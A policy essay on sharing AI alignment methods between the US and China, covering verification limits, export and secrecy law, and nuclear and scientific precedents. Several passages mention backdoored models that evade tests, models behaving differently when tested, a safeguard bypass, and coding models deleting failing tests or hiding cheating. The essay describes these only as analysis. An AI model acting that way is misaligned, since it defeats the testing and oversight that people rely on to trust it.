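Even if all of this worked, it would not prove that a rival's best model is aligned. The rival could prove that it had applied the agreed method to that model, that the model had passed an agreed test, and that it had released that model and no other.

A cryptographic proof needs a statement that a computer can check, such as "these weights give this score on these texts". No one knows how to put "this model will not seek control in a situation that nobody has tried" into that form. Baker and colleagues likewise separate checking a technical rule from deciding whether the rule achieves its purpose.

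A test result is only as reliable as the test. Kane and colleagues built five models with hidden faults and five without, then tried ten standard tests for exposing such faults. None of the tests could tell the two groups apart. If a government ran them on perfectly secure hardware, it would still receive a genuine certificate for a model with a hidden fault. Models that recognise a test and behave better during it cause the same problem, even if nobody planted a fault.

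Proof that a rival followed a procedure is still useful if the sender has good evidence that the procedure works. In the worked example, verification could assure the leader that its rival uses the method, but not that the method halves the rival's risk. The leader has to learn whether it does from its own research. If the method fails on the leader's own models, checking the rival's models more closely will not help.

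## Export controls, secrecy and company ownership

Neither the United States nor China wrote its technology rules with AI alignment in mind, and the American rules restrict confidential exchanges far more than open publication. An alignment researcher in California can publish a new training method online, where a laboratory in Beijing can download it the same day, but she may need a licence from the US government to send the same file privately to one colleague in Beijing.

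### What US rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which are best known in AI for keeping advanced chips out of China. BIS says its October 2022 chip controls, which it strengthened a year later, limit China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage".

The regulations also cover software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A method for training a model not to deceive people is hard to place under this definition, because it isn't obvious which controlled item it would help anyone make. A January 2025 rule would have controlled some model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

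Under BIS's definition of *Export*, anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Stanford's *Deemed Export* (2021) explains that letting someone read a specification, discussing it or demonstrating it can count as a release. The rule exempts permanent residents, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, so a Chinese engineer with a green card can join a conversation that might need a licence if a colleague on a work visa joined it.

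Most academic work falls outside these regulations. BIS defines fundamental research as work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The regulations don't cover results from such research that the researchers intend to publish, but if a company decides to keep a result to itself, the regulations can apply again. The exemption covers only results, so if a company lends a university its unpublished training code for a study, the code stays under the regulations even when the findings do not.

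Cooperation between US and Chinese government agencies falls under a separate science and technology agreement, which the two countries signed in 1979. In December 2024 they amended it and extended it for five years. The State Department said that the new version covers only basic research and does not support the development of critical and emerging technologies. The White House's February 2024 list of these technologies includes AI and has an entry for technologies that improve AI safety. An official joint project on alignment would therefore probably fall outside the agreement, though the agreement doesn't stop universities or companies from working together. Congress is stricter about space and bars NASA from working bilaterally with China without special approval.

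### What Chinese rules cover

Under China's Data Security Law of 2021 and the rules that implement it, a company must pass a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad. Since March 2024, companies have been able to treat data as ordinary unless the authorities have told them or publicly announced that it is important. The law also forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign law-enforcement body without official approval. This could stop a Chinese laboratory from sending the FBI the logs of an AI agent that had broken into an American server.

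China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology and requires public institutions to review information before releasing it. It also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if disclosed. The category is vague enough that a researcher at a state university would be wise to ask before sending anything unpublished to an American.

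China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. In 2020 it added several kinds of AI, including speech recognition and other technology for interactive interfaces. None of those entries is about alignment, but a method for teaching a chatbot to follow instructions might be similar enough to one of them to worry a company's lawyers. In July 2026 Beijing was considering broader controls that would cover weights and training data.

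Travel limits are harder to establish, because they are known from press reports and not from any published law. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told the country's leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid trips to the United States. Researchers pass on a lot of practical knowledge in conversation, so such advice could hinder even work that both countries allow them to publish.

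### A published paper

US law makes it easy for researchers at a Californian university and at Tsinghua to write a paper together on reducing deception and put the code online. The export regulations' section on what counts as *Published* covers anything available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for instance through libraries or open conferences. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the researchers can also send a manuscript to foreign co-authors and reviewers before publication if they intend to make it public. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies whether or not a journal accepts it.

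Some encryption software stays under export regulations even after publication unless its source code meets extra conditions. Most alignment work contains no encryption, but some verification tools contain it, such as the sealed test environment that Schnabl and colleagues built. The designers of these tools would need legal advice before sharing them.

The Tsinghua authors may face extra steps because their university has to check the paper for secrets and any Chinese data in it may need clearance. Hinton's kind of sharing can still mostly take this route, as long as the sender doesn't mind everyone else having the method too.

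### Unpublished code from a company

If an American company doesn't want to publish a method because the code shows how it rewards its models, the exemption for fundamental research doesn't apply. Whether the company needs a licence to transfer the code depends on what the code is for, who receives it and what they will do with it. A lot of ordinary commercial software goes to China without a licence.

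The recipient's identity may be the bigger obstacle. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security put Zhipu, now Z.ai, on its Entity List, so American companies need a licence to send it anything that export regulations cover. Z.ai, whose open model helped contain the Hugging Face agents, can read published American papers on alignment, but an American laboratory can't send it unpublished safety code without permission.

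The company could solve its legal problem by publishing the code, but for some safety work publication is the most dangerous option. Jailbreak prompts that work on many models are safest with the few laboratories that can repair those models, yet agreeing to keep the prompts there would forfeit the exemption. Detailed records of failure often contain material of this kind.

### A joint test of an unreleased model

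In a joint test, Chinese examiners might send questions to an American model over the internet without receiving its weights or code. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models remotely in 2025, but both companies are American. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) that BIS had long held that using software remotely was not an export, and that companies relied on three official opinions BIS issued between 2009 and 2014.

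On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for public use. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

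The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Officials had learned from an Amazon researcher of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns.

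On 26 June the department let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, including foreign staff at those organisations and at Anthropic. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to deal with security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

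The letter's legal basis is still in doubt. One of its two grounds was a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, yet the letter covered foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented and notes that a bill then before Congress would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the supposed export was the weights, the act of answering a question, or the capability itself.

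If the government holds to its reading, it can require a licence before Chinese examiners ask an unreleased American model any questions. It could grant that licence for tests it wants, so the letter mainly limits what laboratories can arrange on their own. The order made no exception for allies. The UK's AI safety institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and under the wording that Anthropic quoted, its British staff would have lost access too.

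### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips can sometimes rent them in other countries. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies headquartered in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. That is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to TechCrunch, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

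Much alignment research, such as the single-chip training runs of Chen and colleagues' agents, falls well below the threshold. A shared cluster for safety experiments on the largest models, of the kind Bucknall and colleagues discuss, could well exceed it if Chinese companies used the cluster. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that the rule also covers remote computing used to train models for Chinese entities, and that existing providers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

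BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that US agencies disagreed about issuing it. The rule came out days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of exchanging best practices with China on testing. His department evidently sees no contradiction between restricting computing power and talking about safety, which is close to the division Hinton proposes.

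China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to Global Times (2026). The dispute over chips gives Chinese officials another reason to suspect American motives, but on the day the rule took effect, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that their countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks.

### Distillation

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of the Chinese company DeepSeek distilling its models, before the three US agencies made their broader accusation in September 2026. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that fear of distillation by a China-linked group contributed to the June letter, but Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

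The dispute complicates sharing alignment methods because some of these methods also train one model on another's outputs. A Chinese laboratory would be doing this if it trained a model on the roughly 2,400 examples that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote for Chen and colleagues. Washington would call this theft unless Anthropic had given permission, in which case it would be cooperation. The number of examples might help distinguish the two, since copying a model's general abilities usually takes far more than 2,400.

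Fear of distillation also leads companies to hide material that safety researchers could use. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it chose not to show users the model's full reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Outside researchers need to see that reasoning to study how well monitoring works.

### What the companies own

The US and Chinese governments have few alignment methods of their own to share. Their institutes mostly test models. The people who train frontier models work for companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and what they learn belongs to their employers.

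US law treats information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. An unpublished way of stopping a coding model from cheating would probably qualify, because customers pay for reliable agents. The company that owns it may share it, subject to export law. An engineer who passes it to a foreign government without permission can go to prison, and so can a federal official who discloses a company's confidential information without legal authority.

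The US government can't simply take a company's trade secrets and give them away. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned safety data that a pesticide maker had submitted to regulators, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses data it had promised to keep confidential. But the company had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the law to warn that disclosure was possible. Congress could apply this to AI by requiring companies to disclose certain safety methods as a condition of selling a frontier model. The June episode shows how strong that kind of pressure can be, since Anthropic agreed to new safeguards within three weeks of losing its two best products.

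Paying would cause less conflict. A government could buy the right to share a company's method, or fund universities to develop methods that nobody owns. The price would depend on the method's commercial value, so methods with the most capability spillover would probably cost the most. Those are also the methods a government would least want to send to a rival. Chinese officials have more informal influence over companies, but Chinese law also protects trade secrets.

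Competition law matters when companies deal with one another directly. US law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging a technique for detecting deception should be fairly safe, and a 1984 statute gives joint research some protection. An agreement not to release models until they pass a common test is riskier, because it could look like a cartel delaying new products. China's competition law exempts agreements that improve technology, but a company relying on the exemption would have to justify the agreement to the authorities.

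Companies give away some alignment work. Anthropic and OpenAI publish the principles they train their models to follow and let anyone reuse them. Chinese companies often release a model's weights, which is more than Hinton asks any country to share. But a published model shows the result of alignment training, not the methods its developer used. Companies tend to publish what helps their reputation or what they lose little by sharing, so a government that relied on voluntary publication would miss much of what it most wanted.

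### Security and safety work

The security case for broad rules is that licensing officials may not be able to tell whether an alignment method would also help a rival's laboratories or army, and a transfer cannot be undone. Under a broad rule, officials can stop a transfer before studying it.

The June letter shows the problem with working that way. For two weeks Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the company's best model, and some of them presumably worked on making it safe. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Because the government acted by private letter, other laboratories had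 to guess what might get them the same treatment. A company in that position has good reason to refuse a Chinese request for a joint test, even one the government would have approved.

The chip controls are easier to defend because they limit how many large models China can train and don't affect most exchanges of alignment methods. The rules on unpublished work and on access to models hinder safety research more, and BIS could relax them without changing the chip controls. It did something similar in 2020, when uncertainty about the Entity List was keeping American engineers out of meetings on technical standards. BIS let US companies release certain technology to the Chinese company Huawei for developing standards, but kept Huawei on the list.

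## Precedent: sharing nuclear safety technology with adversaries

In the early 1960s, soon after the two countries came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, the United States told the Soviet Union about a lock that stops people from using a nuclear weapon without a code, but kept the design of its weapons secret. Hinton proposes much the same division for AI between what to share and what to keep secret. The United States treated later chances to share nuclear safety technology very differently, and its reasons help to show which alignment methods rivals could share.

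### How the lock works

American officials call the lock a permissive action link, or PAL. They wanted it because a congressional group visiting NATO bases around 1960 found that little prevented allied forces from using American nuclear weapons without orders. At one airfield, in Germany or Turkey depending on the account, a foreign pilot was sitting in a plane loaded with American nuclear weapons, ready to take off. The only American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked how he would stop the pilot from leaving without orders, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

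President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to allies in Europe until there were plans to install permissive action links (PALs), according to the National Security Archive. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon, or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

The first locks were mechanical and had three digits. In January 1961 American weapons laboratories proposed an electrical version:

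1. Engineers bury a small decoder deep inside the weapon and run a cable from it to a socket near the surface.
2. The decoder holds a switch open in the circuits that arm the weapon, so the crew cannot arm it.
3. The crew receives a code from higher command and enters it through the socket.
4. If the code is right, the switch closes and the crew can arm the weapon.

To get around this lock, a thief would have to take the weapon apart and put it back together. Later PALs are much harder to defeat. They accept codes of up to 12 digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. Some also have a protective skin that ruins the weapon if someone cuts through it. An engineer could explain the first lock in a paragraph, but explaining the later ones properly would require discussing the parts of the warhead around them.

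PALs guard against unauthorized use of a weapon, while other devices guard against accidental detonation in events such as fires and plane crashes. Modern American weapons keep the electrical parts needed for a detonation in a sealed region, which power can enter only when two switches called strong links are both closed. One closes when an operator enters a particular signal, and the other closes when sensors detect the motion of a proper flight. Parts called weak links fail early in a fire, so the weapon stops working before the heat can damage the strong links. Each strong link has less than a one in a thousand chance of closing by accident. If the two fail independently, the chance of both closing is below one in a million, which is the safety standard for accidents.

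### How the idea reached Moscow

In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, gave a speech at an arms control conference in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which he described permissive action links (PALs), coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The speech was public, and the Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to put similar controls on its own weapons. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared basic PAL designs. They say it could do so because both countries benefited from preventing accidental war, and because early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

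It is less clear what the Soviet Union did with the idea. Some accounts date the first American approach to 1971 and say the Soviets were not interested because they relied on people watching other people. But a former Soviet general implied that his country had technical controls at some point. The accounts may describe different events, since a speech in Michigan is not a formal offer to a government. There is good evidence that the United States was willing to share the lock, but much less evidence that sharing it made Soviet weapons safer.

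The United States was slow to use PALs. Its military resisted them at first, then accepted them because it could spread locked weapons more widely in a crisis and still control them. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the defense secretary learned that many American tactical nuclear weapons still had no PALs. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said the Air Force had for years set the unlock code at its missile silos to eight zeros, though the Air Force denies this. If a government can be slow to adopt a lock it invented, a country that shares an alignment method cannot assume its rival will use it.

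### Why some technology is harder to share

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, published *Keep Your Enemies Safer* in the European Journal of International Relations in 2024. The article compares how the United States handled sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan, and attributes the differences mainly to the technology's complexity. A country can describe a simple device in a speech or a sketch, and the recipient's engineers can work out the rest. For a complex device, they also need practical knowledge that specialists pass on by working together. Those specialists have to discuss how the device fits into real weapons, which risks exposing each side's secrets, so governments allow such work only if they trust each other a good deal.

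The Soviet case fits this explanation because American and Soviet weapons scientists had no working contact in 1962, and the early lock did not require any. Ding cites *Adventures in scientific nuclear diplomacy* (Hecker, 2011), by a former director of Los Alamos, on how late that contact began. The laboratories started working together only in the late 1980s, when their governments asked them to solve a verification problem.

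### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States did not ratify it for 16 years because the two sides disagreed about how to check the size of an explosion. Seismologists can estimate the size from a distance, but the strength of the waves they record depends partly on the rock around the bomb, so the estimates were uncertain.

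The United States wanted the right to use a method called CORRTEX at the test site for every Soviet test above 50 kilotons, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Technicians lower a cable into the ground near the bomb and send electrical pulses along it. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the pulses bounce back from the end of the intact section. Scientists use the timing of the returning pulses to measure how fast the shock wave is moving, and from this they calculate the size of the explosion.

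At a summit in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to test their measurement methods on real explosions (White House statement, Reagan Library, 1988). The United States exploded a bomb in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet Union exploded one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Scientists from both countries were at both sites, and each side measured both explosions with its own equipment so they could compare the visitors' results with the hosts'.

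The Joint Verification Experiment was a large and tense operation. *JVE at Nevada Test Site*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, has photographs of US Air Force crews loading 130,000 pounds (about 59 tonnes) of CORRTEX equipment for the flight to Semipalatinsk. Troy Wade, who took part in the negotiations, recalls in the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004) that the presence of Soviet scientists caused friction among workers at the Nevada site and that both delegations included intelligence agents.

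After the second explosion, the White House said the experiment had shown its own preferred method, CORRTEX, to be effective and not intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The two sides later agreed on how to verify the treaty, which came into force in 1990. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the measurements mattered less than the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists (quoted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Joint Verification Experiment*).

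The experiment went ahead because relations had already improved under Mikhail Gorbachev, so it is weak evidence that technical work can create trust between governments that have none. It is better evidence that rivals can work at each other's most secret sites if they agree beforehand on what to measure. Each side wanted only the size of the explosion and did not need to know how the other's bomb worked. Two governments testing each other's AI models could also agree to measure one thing, such as how often a model deceives its operator. They would find it harder to agree that the result was accurate, because a model, unlike an underground explosion, may behave differently in a test.

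### Russia in the 1990s

After the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, American officials worried less about a Russian attack than about unpaid guards and stolen plutonium. In February 1992 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, flew to Arzamas-16, the secret city where Soviet scientists had built their first atomic bomb. A photograph in Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996) shows the leaders of the laboratory there greeting them at the airport.

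The United States also paid for fences, alarms, radiation detectors and systems for tracking nuclear material in Russia, as well as safer containers and railway cars for moving warheads. In December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange technical information on keeping warheads safe and secure. They did not exchange warhead designs, and much of the work did not require them, because a guard can protect a bunker without knowing how the bombs inside it work.

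The programme that paired American and Russian laboratories to protect nuclear material began in 1994 with a few million dollars and grew quickly. By the end of the 2000s the two countries had improved security at roughly a hundred Russian warhead sites, and Washington had spent billions of dollars on this and related work. Russian scientists had already met many of the Americans during the test ban work, and Ding's theory predicts more sharing when such contacts exist. But Russia also needed the money and no longer seemed an enemy, which could explain the sharing more simply.

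The contacts between weapons scientists weakened years before the two governments formally ended them. In 1996 President Clinton directed American scientists to work with Russian ones on matters related to a complete ban on nuclear tests. Lindemuth (2012), in *Discussions in scientific nuclear diplomacy*, wrote that this should have greatly boosted cooperation and warned that a lack of contact might lead Russia to resume testing. In reply, Hecker (2012) called it "tragic" that there were fewer joint projects than there had been more than 15 years earlier. At the end of 2014, after annexing Crimea, Russia told the United States that it would refuse most further help securing nuclear material on its territory. In October 2016 it suspended an agreement on nuclear research that the two countries had signed three years before.

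The exchange lasted about 20 years, and some of its benefits outlasted it because Russia could keep the fences and detectors after the Americans left. A rival could also keep using a shared alignment method, but the benefit would be less durable, because the method might stop working on the next generation of models and the people who could explain why would no longer be in contact.

### China and Pakistan

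Chinese weapons scientists were interested in permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, in the 1990s, but the United States did not share them. By then the locks were part of complicated warhead systems, and officials feared that explaining them would reveal too much about American weapons. American and Chinese weapons laboratories did begin a modest exchange on how to guard and account for nuclear material, and gave a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998.

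The exchange stopped the following year, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Many American scientists thought the committee had overstated its case. But once Congress suspected that visits between laboratories helped Chinese spies, neither laboratory could continue the conversations needed to share a complex safety system.

China and the United States later resumed some work on protecting civilian nuclear material, and in 2016 they opened a training centre in Beijing. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, has also helped to organise an unofficial dialogue on nuclear security between Chinese and American experts. The experts have met several times since 2018, even when official talks had stopped. They can discuss general practices, but they have no authority to hand over their governments' technology.

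Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the United States feared that extremists might steal one. The New York Times reported in November 2007 that Washington had secretly spent almost $100 million over six years on helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detection equipment and training to help Pakistan guard its arsenal. The Bush administration also considered sharing permissive action links (PALs) but decided that the law did not allow it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States to help Pakistan make nuclear weapons, because Pakistan is not one of the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises.

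Pakistan was wary too, because its officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch", a kind of backdoor that would let Washington turn off their weapons. Pakistan later said it had built its own locks.

These cases support Ding's explanation without proving it. The United States was the sender in all of them, and they differed in more than the complexity of the technology. Pakistan might have received PALs under a different treaty, and China might have received more without the spying scandal. The Soviet case is the most informative because the United States shared the early lock with the country it feared most, so hostility alone did not prevent sharing when the technology was simple.

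### Whether an alignment method resembles the early lock

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) applies Ding's findings to cooperation on AI safety and to proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI". The most literal version would be a code lock on a model's weights or on the chips that run it. This would help against thieves and rogue employees, and rivals could probably exchange the idea as safely as the United States shared the first PAL. But it wouldn't stop a model from misbehaving while an authorised person is using it. Alignment is more like the strong and weak links, which make the weapon itself less likely to detonate without an order.

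Some alignment methods are still as easy to describe as the early lock. A laboratory could tell a rival in one sentence that it uses a second model to read the first model's reasoning, and the rival's engineers could build their own version. A fix for the model that deletes failing tests is harder to share, like a lock built into the warhead, because engineers from both companies might have to compare secret training runs before the fix worked on the rival's model.

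Researchers have already published many of the simple methods, which is a problem for Hinton's proposal. In 1962 the United States had a simple, useful device that the Soviet Union may not have thought of, but much of what remains secret in AI is complicated, commercially valuable or both. Ding's theory suggests that rivals could share this material only after their scientists had worked together for some time, so American and Chinese AI laboratories would have to begin with easier projects.

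A country can pass on complex knowledge while revealing less if it only comments on the other side's plans. In the 1970s the United States secretly helped France, an ally, with its nuclear weapons. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed in 1989 that American scientists had used "negative guidance," in which the French described their plans and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. An AI laboratory could similarly comment on a rival's training plan and warn that one step had taught the laboratory's own models to hide their cheating. However, the rival would have to disclose its plan and could never be sure that the warning was honest, and China would have much less reason to trust the answers than France had.

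### Where the comparison breaks down

Engineers could show that a PAL worked. They could enter wrong codes, try to break in and measure how often a switch failed. Nobody can yet verify the kind of alignment Hinton wants in this way. A capable AI agent might also look for ways around its safeguards, which a bomb does not do.

American officials could share the permissive action link (PAL), a lock for nuclear weapons, without making Soviet bombs more destructive, whereas some alignment methods also make a model more capable. The PAL still had military value. It allowed the United States to place weapons with allies and move them around in a crisis with less fear of losing control, much as a reliable alignment method would allow an army to use AI more widely. The Kennedy administration accepted that a safer Soviet arsenal might also be more usable. It could accept this risk because both countries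 already had enough weapons to destroy each other and a lock would not change which of them was ahead, whereas American and Chinese AI laboratories are still competing for the lead.

Governments also owned the nuclear weapons, the locks on them and the laboratories' secrets. When the Kennedy administration decided to talk about PALs, one of its own lawyers could describe them in a speech. An American president who wanted to disclose an unpublished alignment method would first have to get it from the company that developed it.

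## Precedent: joint science between rival states

Joint science is closer to Hinton's idea of every country sharing what it finds than the nuclear lock case was, because both sides contribute. The United States described its lock, and the Soviet Union only had to listen. Rival states have worked together on fusion, smallpox, particle physics and space flight, in some cases for decades and in one for a single mission.

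### Fusion

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases the energy that powers the sun and the hydrogen bomb. In the early 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each tried in secret to control it well enough to generate electricity. They kept the work secret because it had grown out of weapons research and because a fusion reactor's neutrons could turn uranium into plutonium for bombs.

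In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, who had run the Soviet nuclear programme since 1943, came to Britain with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and gave a lecture at Harwell, the centre of British nuclear research. According to ITER's *60 years ago*, he told about 300 physicists that his country had worked on controlled fusion for six years, and he showed them equations, diagrams and high-speed photographs of experiments. He admitted that some results were still unexplained. His listeners learned that Soviet scientists had been trying much the same approaches as British and American ones.

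Kurchatov asked for nothing in return, but his lecture put pressure on the West. A week later a member of parliament asked whether Britain would release equivalent information (Hansard, 1956). American officials suspected a trick to make naive physicists give away secrets, and it took time to persuade them that fusion research was still basic science. The United States and Britain had released most of their fusion research by January 1958, and they released the rest on 30 August, two days before a United Nations conference on nuclear energy opened in Geneva. Each country kept its bomb designs secret. The United States also kept much of its later work on laser fusion secret until the 1990s, because crushing a pellet of fuel with lasers involves some of the same physics as a bomb.

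Nobody knows for certain why the Soviet Union went first. ITER thinks Kurchatov probably believed that no single nation had the resources to solve the problem, and that he also enjoyed showing his hosts how advanced his country was. He disclosed little of commercial value. The United States and Britain said in their official announcement, reported in The Press' *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies* (1958), that useful fusion power might still need many years of effort.

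The openness proved useful ten years later. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported that a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak had reached much higher temperatures than Western machines, and many Western scientists doubted the claim. The next year a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow, measured the temperature and confirmed the result. American laboratories soon began building tokamaks too.

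The largest tokamak is ITER, a reactor under construction in southern France, which grew out of a proposal that Mikhail Gorbachev made to Ronald Reagan in 1985. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU pays about 45 percent of the construction cost and the others about 9 percent each, mostly by making components. Making components gives every member's industry some practice in building a reactor, but Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* explains that contributing this way also makes the total cost hard to state.

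ITER's known costs have risen sharply. The project was supposed to cost about $5 billion and begin testing in 2020, but by 2024 its budget was more than $22 billion, according to Energy Connects' *Costs Jump at World’s Biggest Nuclear-Fusion Project With Delays*. That July, the project's director-general announced a new schedule that would add another €5 billion. *The ITER Project* (Barabaschi, 2024) reports that the start of research has moved to 2034, and the first use of the fuel a power station would burn has moved from 2035 to 2039. Assembly has gone better since then. In late November 2026, workers installed the seventh of the nine sections of the reactor's core, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

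Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted deliveries of Russian parts, but Russia stayed in the project and shipped a magnet nine metres across to France the following winter.

### Smallpox

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) wipe out smallpox. The Soviet Union had stopped the disease from spreading at home by 1936, but travellers still brought in hundreds of cases a year. Every rich country had to keep vaccinating its population against imported cases, and Zhdanov argued that getting rid of the virus everywhere would cost less.

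The United States would have benefited from the smallpox plan as much as anyone, yet it did not back it for seven years. The historian Manela, in *A Pox on Your Narrative*, explains that Washington was paying for a campaign against malaria that gave the Soviets no role, and saw the plan as a Soviet bid for leadership. President Johnson changed course in 1965, when the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poor countries. The WHO began a properly funded campaign in 1967, a year in which smallpox killed about two million people. The last natural case occurred in 1977.

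The Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses of vaccine. The United States gave 190 million doses, mostly to West and Central Africa, and more money than the Soviet Union. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of the campaign's official history, puts all international aid from 1967 to 1979 at $98 million, including $25.0 million from the United States, $15.7 million from Sweden and $8.8 million from the Soviet Union.

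The Soviet figure is misleadingly low, because donors set the prices for the vaccine they gave. These prices averaged $17 per thousand doses, while vaccine cost industrialised countries $30 to $40 per thousand to make. At that cost, all the doses the Soviet Union gave from 1958 onwards would have been worth $51 million to $68 million. The countries where smallpox was still spreading spent about $200 million of their own money.

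The two superpowers shared smallpox vaccine and methods of making it, and laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta divided the analysis of samples. The Soviet Union was also secretly developing smallpox as a weapon, according to Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in its biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992.

Manela thinks the campaign survived partly because national leaders paid it little attention once they had approved it, which left it to officials who respected one another's competence. The American who ran it, Donald Henderson, quietly sorted out faults in Soviet vaccine to avoid embarrassing Moscow. The WHO could also take the credit, which neither superpower would have given the other. Henderson later remembered the collaboration as almost trouble-free, but Manela finds a more fragile relationship in the archives.

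### CERN

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, began as a project of twelve European states, and the Soviet bloc set up its own institute at Dubna, near Moscow, in 1956. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) rules out "work for military requirements" and obliges the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them available. A member may still withhold any information if it thinks releasing it would harm its security. Members pay in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote.

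CERN formalised its cooperation with Soviet institutes in 1967, and the arrangement outlasted the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. One of CERN's detectors contains brass from more than a million Soviet navy shell casings, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases* (2024). Before Russia invaded Ukraine, about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN.

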